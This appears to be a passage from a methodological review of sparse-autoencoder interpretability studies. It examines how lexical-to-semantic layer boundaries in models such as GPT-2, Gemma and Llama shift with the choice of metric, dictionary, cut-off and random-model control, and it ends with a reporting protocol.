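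The decimal places also depend on assuming steady change between measured layers. Heap and colleagues trained a dictionary for only every fourth layer of Pythia 6.9B, so any boundary in that model is uncertain by up to four layers even with the metric fixed.

### Published depth profiles

The table below compares profiles from seven studies, two of which use no dictionary. Takahashi and colleagues scored the models' own neurons. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares whole activations across the layers of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The last column gives the layer or depth where a reader would most naturally place a boundary, though the researchers don't always claim one there.

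| Study | Model and dictionary | Metric | Shape over depth | Apparent boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small, public dictionaries | Single-token test on activations | 331 features in layer 0, 17 in layer 1, at most 4 in any later layer | Between layers 0 and 1 |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | Decoder vector close to one token's embedding | 82 features in layer 0, 157 in layer 2, 51 in layer 19, 101 in layer 25 | None |
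| Heap and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 6.9B, TopK | Token distribution entropy | Rises over the layers | None |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope | Input and output scores | Input scores high in the first half, output scores high in the last third, both low between | Two, at about 50% and 66% of depth |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope | Coherent token list, either projection | U-shape | One on each side of the trough |
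| Liu and Deng | Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | Coherent input list | High at first, negligible after the first third | Within the first third |
| Liu and Deng | Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | Coherent output list | Near zero at first, over 50% in the last layer | Late layers |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Ordinary 24-layer models, neurons | Token entropy | High, sharp fall in layers 5–7, then a gradual rise | Layers 5–7 |
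| *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | Type of feature, among those active on over 10% of tokens | Structural, then semantic, then output-oriented | Around layer 10 and near the end |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and others, no dictionary | Decoding the current token; recognising paraphrases | Token hardest to decode in the middle; paraphrases recognised more reliably only in later layers | A trough at 40–60% of depth |

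The apparent boundaries range from the first layers to the last third of the model. Most rows differ in model, dictionary and metric at once, so we can't tell which of these causes the disagreement. To isolate the metric's effect, we need cases where researchers scored the same features in different ways.

### Several scores for the same GPT-2 features

Layer 0 of the public GPT-2 dictionaries is an extreme case. These dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream as it enters each layer, so at layer 0 it contains only the token's embedding and its position. Every feature there is therefore context-free by any measure of context dependence, but only 1.35% of them pass Cho and colleagues' single-token test.

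Layer 8 shows a similar spread. The lower three rows of this table use the *Tokenized SAEs* results described earlier, which are for the same dictionary.

| Criterion | Share of layer 8 features |
|---|---|
| Passes the single-token test | 0.004% (one feature) |
| A researcher labelled it as responding to a single token | 43% (9 of 21) |
| A researcher labelled it as responding to a single token or a collection of tokens | 62% (13 of 21) |
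| Fires on some token without preceding text | 76% |

With only 21 labelled features, the 43% is compatible with a true share of about 24% to 63%. Even the lower end is thousands of times the share that passes the single-token test. Under a 50% rule, the isolated-token test would put layer 8 well before the boundary, while the single-token test would put it far past the boundary.

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* describes the sharp early change in GPT-2 as consistent with a boundary between token identity and compositional processing, in which the model combines information from several tokens. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on single-token counts. Cho and colleagues find the 50 directions along which each layer's decoder vectors vary most, and measure how well they align with the next layer's 50. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the alignment in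 GPT-2 is 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 between later adjacent layers.

For two random sets of 50 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the expected alignment is at most $\sqrt{50/768} \approx 0.255$. The main directions in layers 0 and 1 are therefore hardly more similar than chance. This sharp change occurs between the raw embedding and the output of the first layer. We would expect a break there even if later layers continued to process mostly individual words.

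Gemma 2 2B shows that this break can occur without a decline in single-token features. When Cho and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers, 83% of Gemma's layer 0 features had no close counterpart in layer 1, almost as many as the 87% in GPT-2. But the number of single-token features rose from 82 in layer 0 to 156 in layer 1. Matching features would therefore put a lexical-to-semantic boundary between these layers, but counting single-token features would not, since the count should fall at such a boundary.

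The layer numbers don't correspond exactly either. Gemma Scope's dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream as it leaves each layer, so Gemma's layer 0 is comparable to layer 1 in the GPT-2 dictionaries, where the single-token test finds only 17 features. Gemma Scope has no counterpart to GPT-2's layer 0, which holds 91% of the single-token features. Features are concentrated in GPT-2 and spread out in Gemma partly because the layers are labelled differently, and partly because the detectors differ.

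### Opposite slopes in Llama 3.1 8B

Liu and Deng provide the cleanest comparison because they apply the same three criteria to the same Llama features twice. With the input projection, which compares the encoder vector with the embedding matrix, the share of token-coherent features starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. With the output projection, which compares the decoder vector with the unembedding matrix, the share starts near zero and climbs to over 50%. Whether these features seem to belong to the early or late layers therefore depends on which projection a researcher uses.

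Both shares are below 1% at layer 11, where Liu and Deng divide the model into an input phase and an output phase, so at least 98% of the features there have no coherent token list on either side. The division is useful for their analysis, but it doesn't mark a change from lexical to semantic features.

The two projections use different vectors and different matrices, so either difference could explain the opposite slopes. Cho and colleagues' decoder detector helps separate these explanations because it pairs the decoder vector with the input embedding matrix. About 65% of the LlamaScope features it selects are in the first seven of the 32 layers. Its profile falls with depth, like that of the input projection, even though the detector uses the same vector as the output projection. This suggests that the choice of matrix matters more than the choice of vector, though the selection rules also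 differ.

Liu and Deng's method of setting cut-offs would also largely determine where a 50% rule placed the boundary. For the output projection, each of the three cut-offs is the median in layer 20, so half of that layer's features fail any one criterion and at most half can pass all three. If the share of features passing all three rises steadily from layer to layer, it can't reach 50% before layer 20, whatever the model has learned. For the input projection, the cut-offs are calibrated on layer 3, so a share that falls steadily can't stay above 50% after that layer.

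Liu and Deng checked how much the profiles depend on strictness by moving all the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The average share of Llama features that pass falls from 33.4% to 6.9% for the output projection and from 12.5% to 3.2% for the input projection. The order of the layers changes much less, with a rank correlation with the original order of at least 0.97 for outputs and at least 0.79 for inputs.

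The overall shapes of the profiles are fairly robust to the choice of cut-off, as Liu and Deng argue, but a boundary set at a fixed percentage moves with it. A stricter cut-off lowers the share of features that pass in every layer, so where the share falls across layers it drops below the fixed percentage earlier, and where it rises it reaches that percentage later. The apparent gap between the input and output phases grows even though the model hasn't changed.

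### The U-shape in Gemma 2

In Gemma 2, Liu and Deng find the same U-shape with both projections. The share of token-coherent features is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. A fixed cut-off can cross a U-shaped curve twice, and there is no more reason to call one crossing the boundary than the other.

Cho and colleagues describe Gemma's single-token features as distributed over layers 0 to 4, but their counts for Gemma 2 9B also have two peaks. The counts rise from 76 in layer 0 to 157 in layer 4, fall to 42 in layers 25 and 26, and rise again to 141 in the last layer. The agreement with Liu and Deng is encouraging, but the two results are not independent because both methods compare features with the same tied vocabulary matrix.

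Arad and colleagues' scores help explain the two sides of the U. In Gemma 2 2B, input scores are high until about layer 13, and output scores are high from about layer 17. Early features tend to fire on the tokens in their lists, while late features tend to promote the tokens in theirs. Llama and Gemma may therefore share a pattern in which an early group of features relates to input tokens and a late group to output tokens. The two groups appear as opposite slopes in Llama, which has separate matrices, and as a single U in Gemma, which has a tied matrix.

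Removing features has effects broadly consistent with this account. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a token-coherent feature changed the logit of its top listed token by a median of 1.4 in layer 5, 0.8 in layer 20 and 7.1 in layer 40. Features on both sides of the U pass the same coherence test, but the late ones affect the output much more. The early ones also have some effect, so the division into reading and writing isn't absolute.

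The gap between Arad and colleagues' two phases also depends on their use of medians. A layer's median output score can be near zero even if almost half of its features score high. Across all layers, about 40% of features have an output score of at least 0.01. The last third of the layers contains only about a third of all features, so some of those high-scoring features must lie earlier. Plotting the share of each layer's features that score at least 0.01 would probably show the output phase starting at an earlier layer than the median does.

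### What the middle layers contain

A low share of token-coherent features in the middle layers means that few features there line up with particular tokens. The rest could be doing several things, so the low share doesn't show that these layers are semantic.

Features without coherent token lists may direct attention. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the matrices that determine which positions the next layer's attention heads read from. In Gemma 2, the scores are highest in the middle layers, roughly the reverse of the U-shape. Features without coherent token lists also tend to score higher than those with them.

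To test whether this matters when the model runs, they looked for features that, in a simulated attention step, give over 95% of their attention to just ten other features. In every layer, removing such a feature changed the attention pattern a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a control. The simulation used to select these features is unrealistic because all the features in the dictionary compete for attention, when only a small number are active at once. But the removal experiment used real text, so it is good evidence that many features have a role that the lexical–semantic distinction leaves out.

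*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also studies Gemma 2 2B, but only the features active on more than 10% of tokens. Among these, the features that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10. They depend on context and fire on many token types, so they would fall in the same cell of the grid as the debt feature, although they have nothing to do with meaning.

In the middle layers, some dense features stay active over long passages and seem to follow the topic. They tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and the active member often switches when the topic changes. The researchers steered the model's text towards one member of a pair, then asked a language model which member's activating examples the result resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text,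 but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

This suggests that the features track a text's topic, whatever it is, without representing any particular topic. They are semantic in the sense that they depend on meaning supplied by context. But an explainer that looked for one concept shared by examples from many texts would probably not find one, and a rubric based on such examples wouldn't count the features as semantic.

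Near the output, some dense features promote or suppress tokens that share a first letter. One in layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Token entropy would probably rank it among the least lexical features in the model, even though its effect concerns only spelling. Dense features are a small share of the dictionary, but each fires very often, so a profile that weighted features by activity would give them far more influence than one that counted each feature once.

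### The same detector on two dictionaries

Changing the dictionary can alter a profile as much as changing the metric can. Cho and colleagues applied the decoder detector to two sets of dictionaries for each of two Gemma models. The limit of 1% per layer allows at most 164 features for Gemma Scope and 328 for the wider BatchTopK dictionaries.

| Model and dictionaries | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
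|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 82 | 134 | 103 | 93 | 55 | 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 260 | 298 | 242 | 151 | 83 | 166 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 89 | 142 | 148 | 139 | 114 | 135 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 236 | 25 | 30 | 61 | 153 | 161 |

The two profiles for Gemma 2 2B are fairly similar, though the BatchTopK one peaks later, in layers 5–9. The last seven layers contain only 17% of the BatchTopK features, although Cho and colleagues describe these features as concentrated in later layers.

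In Gemma 3 1B, the profiles hardly resemble each other. The BatchTopK dictionaries show a deep trough from layer 4 to layer 10, while the Gemma Scope dictionaries are close to the detector's limit in most of the same layers. A reader might infer from the BatchTopK profile that the model stops representing individual words after the first few layers, but the Gemma Scope profile does not support that inference.

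These dictionaries also show why statistical significance is a poor measure of how an effect varies with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, the evidence that removing BatchTopK features lowers their token's logit is strongest in layers 6–9. Those layers have the most features to test, and p-values shrink as samples grow. The average change in the logit, however, is much larger in the last quarter of the model.

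### Features and neurons

Heap et al. and Takahashi et al. use closely related measures of token entropy but report very different patterns across layers. Heap et al. find that the entropy of dictionary features rises over the layers of trained Pythia models. Takahashi et al. find that the entropy of neurons in their ordinary 24-layer models starts at 9.3 to 9.5, drops sharply in layers 5–7, and then rises to between 8 and 9 near the output. They interpret this as the model capturing features broadly, then specialising, and then becoming more abstract again.

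The high entropy in the early layers doesn't show that those layers are abstract. Each token starts with its own vector, and nearly every number in that vector is nonzero. A neuron therefore has some activation on almost every token, which gives it high entropy even if the current token determines its value. A dictionary can split the same vector into features that each fire on few tokens, which gives them low entropy. The two studies also use different models and texts, but the difference between neurons and features could by itself explain their opposite starting points.

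In the TopK versions of these models, entropy is 6 to 7 in every layer except the last two, where it jumps. Takahashi and colleagues left out the TopK step in those two layers, so a rule that places the boundary at the steepest change would mark a difference in architecture.

### Lexical and semantic information without a dictionary

When a method sorts features into lexical and semantic ones, the two shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one appears as a rise in the other. Rizwan and colleagues avoid this by measuring the two kinds of information separately. In many models, both are weak around 40–60% of the way through the layers.

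The test for lexical information is a simple classifier, trained at each layer to identify the current token. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector, and compares the result with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The classifier does very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Its performance partly recovers in later layers, then drops again near the end.

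For semantic information, one of their tests uses sets of three sentences. As an invented example, take "The cat is under the table" as the starting sentence $a$, "Beneath the table there is a cat" as the paraphrase $p$, and "The table is under the cat" as the distractor $d$, which reuses the words but changes the meaning. A layer passes if its vectors for the sentences satisfy

$$\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

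If the three distances were in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time. Lower rates mean that shared words have more influence than shared meaning. The models separate paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in later layers. Failures remain common even in these layers on the harder of the two datasets, which changes objects, attributes and relations.

The rise of semantic information therefore doesn't coincide with the loss of lexical information. A boundary where the current token becomes hard to decode would come well before one where the model recognises paraphrases. Because the token becomes easier to decode again in later layers, the token-based boundary could be crossed again in the opposite direction.

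Choices within these tests also change the profile. The paraphrase test needs one vector per sentence, whereas the classifier works on individual tokens. When Rizwan and colleagues averaged all the token vectors, the paraphrase test's success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. When they used only the last token's vector, the rate typically stayed level or rose slowly over the same layers.

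They also tested each layer on a standard set of tasks for text embeddings. Performance dips in the middle layers for classification, retrieval and judging the similarity of sentences. It stays almost constant for reranking, which sorts search results by relevance, and generally improves with depth for clustering. All these tasks supposedly measure semantic information in the same activations, but only some show the dip.

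The middle layers may compress the text and lose detail, but this can't fully explain the dip. A measure of how varied the token vectors are does fall towards the middle of the models and rise again, which is consistent with compression. However, Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in a model where this measure stayed roughly constant.

Further training can also move the boundary. The ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of the same model have nearly the same success rate on paraphrases up to about the middle layers. After that, the instruction-tuned version improves faster, so it would reach any threshold above the middle-layer success rate at an earlier layer.

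## Testing whether a boundary belongs to the model, the dictionary or the metric

A reported boundary depends on a model, a dictionary, and a metric with its thresholds. To find out where the boundary comes from, a researcher can change one of these at a time and see whether the boundary moves. An untrained model is a sensible first test, because a boundary that also appears there can't be a result of training.

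### Random models

Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
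| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | The model's own starting embeddings |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every position |

A token has the same embedding each time it occurs in every version except the noise control. There, a token such as "bank" gets a different vector each time, so no feature's activation can depend on which token is present.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each dictionary, used Llama 3.1 70B to describe each one, and then ran the fuzzing test with the same model. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

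Random versions of Pythia 70M scored lower than the trained model, but the gap narrowed in larger models. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. This effect of model size may explain why Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. Detection scores and standard reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

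A random network can have explainable features because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an activation is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The same sparse list $z$ describes the new vector. Only the directions have changed, from $D$ to $WD$, and a dictionary can learn the new ones. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a random MLP made them easier to encode sparsely. Pure noise also became easier to encode sparsely, so a random network may also create some apparent structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

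### What the random models show about each metric

A change in explainer scores with depth can be as misleading as a high score. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, fuzzing scores tend to fall in later layers in both the trained and random versions, so the fall alone doesn't show that later features are more abstract and harder to describe.

Feature descriptions can make a random model look semantic. In layer 12 of a re-randomised Pythia 6.9B, one feature fires on "small" in all three printed examples, but the explainer describes it as "Adjectives describing size", along with words for things of that size. A feature in layer 24 fires on "tasks" in its printed examples, but its description also includes responsibilities and jobs. A researcher who sorted features by these descriptions could easily find semantic features in the late layers of an untrained model.

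Token entropy separates trained from random models better, because it rises over the layers only in the trained one. That rise therefore seems to come from training. Entropy also tends to be lower in the random models, because features that respond to one or a few tokens appear without any learning. Finding many of these features in an early layer is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned to do there.

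High entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning either. The noise control, whose input contains no information about the text, has consistently high entropy, so a researcher who treated high entropy as semantic would rank it among the most semantic versions.

Plotting entropy against the fuzzing score for individual features is more informative. In the noise control, features have high entropy and poor descriptions. In the random versions, descriptions generally get worse as entropy rises. This trend is weaker in the trained model, which also has some features with both high entropy and good descriptions. Each of these features fires on many tokens that one description covers, as the month and debt features would.

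Heap and colleagues interpret features with high entropy and accurate descriptions as complex semantic features that only training produces. We agree that these are the best candidates, but a feature that follows a spelling rule, such as one for words that begin with R, would also have high entropy and an accurate description.

The experiment didn't measure context dependence, for which a random control is especially important. The architecture alone makes context dependence rise, so a boundary based on the share of variance that the token explains could also appear in an untrained model. Only the difference between the trained and untrained models would be evidence of learning.

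Weight-based metrics need the same control. The version that keeps the trained embeddings is useful because those embeddings may already place month names close together. A dictionary trained on random layers could therefore contain a feature with a coherent list of months, even though the layers contributed nothing to it.

### Another dictionary on the same model

A boundary that is absent from the random model could still depend on the dictionary. By Cho and colleagues' activation test, single-token features are 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as in the LlamaScope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. This is the largest difference they report between families of dictionaries.

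They acknowledge that this comparison changes almost everything at once, including the language model, its tokenizer and training data, and the dictionary's width, training and conversion. They treat the number as motivation and base their conclusions on comparisons within one model.

The ratio may also depend on a single feature. Cho and colleagues divide the count across all layers by the width of one layer, so the 0.14% they report for Gemma 2 9B is 23 features divided by 16,384. For Llama, with a width of 32,768, a count of one would make the ratio exactly 46, and a count of two would make it 23. Even a count of one is hard to explain, because no LlamaScope feature reaches the test's minimum gap ratio.

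Their decoder detector finds only a twofold difference. It selects 3,759 features in Gemma 2 9B and 2,872 in Llama, or 0.55% and 0.27% of all features. The detector's limit of 1% per layer may hide some of the gap, but much of the 46-fold difference evidently comes from the activation test.

Comparisons within a model avoid most of these problems. Cho and colleagues paired features from two dictionaries when both features pointed at the same token in the same layer. They then removed each feature in turn and measured how much the token's rank changed.

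| Dictionaries compared | Models and layers | Matched pairs | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, many layers | 627 | 278 and 196 |
| TopK and JumpReLU, equal width | Gemma 2 2B, layer 1 | 142 | 200 and 311 |

JumpReLU features have the smaller effect in the top row and the larger one in the bottom row. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families, which leaves the training data, width and other parts of the training recipe as possible causes.

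The opposite signs are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the rows also differ in layers, widths and the type of TopK. A third comparison supports the conclusion more directly. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, removing features from another dictionary did about three times as much damage as removing Gemma Scope features, even though both dictionaries use JumpReLU. Cho and colleagues suggest that the lengths of the decoder vectors partly explain the difference.

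Agreement between the two dictionaries varied with the type of token. For 474 matched pairs in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers counted how many later layers each removal significantly disrupted, and treated the dictionaries as agreeing if the counts differed by at most two. The dictionaries agreed on 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, 48% for content words and 29% for function words.

The 85 function-word pairs cover only 21 tokens, so the last figure is less certain than the number of pairs suggests. One of those tokens is "al" from "et al.", which isn't a function word in the usual sense. Still, researchers who test whether a result carries over to another dictionary should include ordinary words as well as distinctive ones like "operatorname".

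### Architecture, width and feature splitting

The 1% limit on Cho and colleagues' decoder detector also explains much of the similarity between types of dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where six of the eight had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features. The limit also hides any effect of dictionary width. Single-token features make up 1.00% (654) of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 features and 0.96% (158) of one with about 16,000.

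The activation test doesn't have this limit. In GPT-2, the share of single-token features rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the dictionary widened from 4 to 32 times the activation size. Their number rose roughly fifteenfold, from about 25 to 364, while the dictionary grew eightfold.

This can happen in the same dictionary as the seemingly conflicting result from Bricken and colleagues, whose letter P feature split by context in larger dictionaries. Extra features may give less common words their own features while splitting the features for very common tokens by context. The single-token count would then rise while some of the most active features became context-dependent, so the two metrics would move the boundary in opposite directions.

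Feature absorption can have a similar effect. It occurs when other features partly take over a concept that one main feature should represent. If a feature for "savings bank" takes over in some sentences, the feature that should fire on every "bank" no longer fires there. That feature then looks context-dependent, although the model may still represent the word in the same way. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more training data didn't consistently reduce absorption.

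### Training data and random seeds

Ghosh and colleagues mainly studied how much data a dictionary needs. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They matched features between two dictionaries by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings linked it to the same feature with a similarity above 0.7.

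These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionary | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the full dictionary's at 25 to 50 million tokens. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a model's activations about equally well even when most of their features differ.

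A feature's class can change along with its direction. In one poorly aligned pair, the explainer described the 5-million-token feature as "The word *average*" with surrounding mathematical expressions, and its counterpart as mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Only the first description names a word. Both features in a closely aligned pair were for comparative adjectives and adverbs.

The percentages may overstate how well features would reappear if a dictionary were trained from a different random seed. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same weights.

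Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction, but the subspaces they span do reappear.

None of this shows that a boundary would move between seeds. Two dictionaries could have few features in common and still have the same share of lexical features in every layer. Ghosh and colleagues studied only one layer of each model, so their results can't show whether the boundary moves. A direct test would be to train several dictionaries per layer with different seeds and plot a separate profile for each seed. Repeating the profile with only the features that reappear across seeds would also help, since a plain count weights stable and unstable features equally.

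The choice of training activations matters as well as their number. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were far apart, the explainer score was higher than with random selection in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. A difference in explainer scores between two layers could therefore partly reflect what each dictionary was trained on.

### Threshold sweeps

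A boundary that stays in place when the dictionary changes may still depend on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng varied the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile for all three models and both projections. The rank correlations in the table compare the layer order at each step with the order at the median.

| Projection | Model | Lowest rank correlation, 25th–75th percentile | Lowest rank correlation, 40th–60th percentile | Average share passing at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles |
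|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gemma 2 2B | 0.971 | 0.992 | 50.4%, 24.0%, 9.9% |
| Output | Gemma 2 9B | 0.953 | 0.993 | 50.5%, 25.6%, 10.0% |
| Output | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.997 | 33.4%, 20.8%, 6.9% |
| Input | Gemma 2 2B | 0.720 | 0.878 | 48.8%, 24.7%, 2.7% |
| Input | Gemma 2 9B | 0.905 | 0.978 | 44.9%, 25.2%, 4.5% |
| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.785 | 0.964 | 12.5%, 8.9%, 3.2% |

The output profiles are very stable, but the input profile of Gemma 2 2B is less so. In a 26-layer model, a rank correlation of 0.72 means that a layer typically moves five to six places in the ranking, compared with about two places at 0.97.

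Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't fix the layer where a profile crosses a line, because it takes only the order of the layers into account. The following shares are invented:

| Cut-offs | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Strict | 60% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 8% |

Both profiles fall at every step, so their rank correlation is 1. But the lenient profile reaches 50% at layer 10.7 and the strict one at layer 2.0:

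$$8 + 4 \times \frac{60-50}{60-45} \approx 10.7, \qquad 0 + 4 \times \frac{60-50}{60-40} = 2.0$$

The layer where the share falls fastest also depends on the metric. The lenient profile falls at a constant rate, while the strict one falls fastest at the start. But if two metrics have a perfect rank correlation across layers, they agree on which layers have the highest and lowest shares. For a U-shaped profile like Gemma's, the layer with the lowest share is therefore a safer result than the layer where the curve crosses a fixed percentage.

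Liu and Deng kept the calibration layer fixed throughout the sweep. Moving it would change the cut-offs for the three criteria by different amounts, which could change the shape of the profile as well as its height. A full test would vary the calibration layer too and report the boundary for every combination.

### Agreement feature by feature

Two metrics can place the boundary at the same layer and still disagree about which features are lexical. Layer 6 of the earlier four-feature example shows how. Of every 1,000 features in that layer, 100 are like the every-bank feature, and 300 each are like the month, financial-bank and debt features.

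| | Context-free | Context-dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token type | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Many token types | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

At this layer, 40% of the features are lexical if the term means "fires on one token type", and 40% are lexical if it means "context-free", but only 100 features meet both definitions. Both shares first fall to 40% at this layer, so a researcher who used 40% as the cutoff would find the same boundary with either metric and might mistakenly conclude that each confirms the other.

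Cohen's kappa detects the problem. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that we would expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The metrics agree on the 100 every-bank features and the 300 debt features, so $p_o = 0.40$. The expected agreement is $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.52$, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.40 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = -0.25$$

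The metrics therefore agree less often than they would by chance.

Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high. The estimated counts for Cho and colleagues' GPT-2 features, sorted by the single-token test and by whether the description contains the top token, are an example:

| | Description contains the token | Description doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the single-token test | 233 | 131 |
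| Fails the single-token test | 23,564 | 270,984 |

The two criteria agree on 92% of features, but kappa is only 0.02. Nearly all the agreement comes from features that are lexical by neither criterion. Kappa could not be much higher here, because the criteria select such different numbers of features. Even if all 364 single-token features had matching descriptions, kappa would be only 0.03.

It is therefore better to set the cut-offs so that both metrics select the same share of features, such as the most lexical 20%, before calculating kappa. A rank correlation between the raw scores avoids cut-offs.

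Cross-tables can also show how much each criterion in a combined test adds, by counting the features that fail only that criterion. Liu and Deng found that dropping any one of their three criteria raised the share of features that passed, and they take this as confirmation that the criteria are complementary. But dropping a criterion can never lower that share, so the direction of the change is uninformative.

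### A reporting protocol

A study that reports a boundary between lexical and semantic layers should include the following:

1. **The contrast.** State whether "lexical" refers to the number of token types, independence from context, the effect on the output, or word form. Say how the definition classifies the month and financial-bank features, since these are the cases on which definitions differ.
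2. **Three kinds of measure.** Report at least one measure each of token-specificity, context dependence and effect on the output. Token entropy, the share of variance that the token explains, and the change in the output after removing the feature would cover all three.
3. **Full distributions.** Show the distribution of each score in every layer, both with features counted once and with features weighted by how often they fire. State whether layer 0 comes before or after the model's first layer.
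4. **Random models.** Apply the whole procedure, including the rule for placing the boundary, to a re-randomised model and to the noise control.
5. **Other dictionaries.** Repeat the analysis with a different seed, width and training method, changing one at a time.
6. **Thresholds.** Vary the cut-offs and any calibration layer, and give the boundary as a range.
7. **Agreement.** Publish a cross-table and kappa for each pair of metrics in each layer, with cut-offs that select equal shares.
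8. **A hand-checked sample.** Have at least two people classify features under a written definition without seeing the layer or the scores. Draw some features from every cell of the cross-table, because the cells where metrics disagree show what each one misses. Weight the results by the size of the cells when estimating a layer's overall share.

The size of the hand-checked sample also limits how precisely a study can locate a boundary. With 100 randomly chosen features per layer, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The boundary is then uncertain by about one layer in each direction if the share falls by 10 points per layer, and by about five layers if it falls by 2 points per layer. An uncertainty of five layers is too large to justify reporting the boundary to a decimal place.
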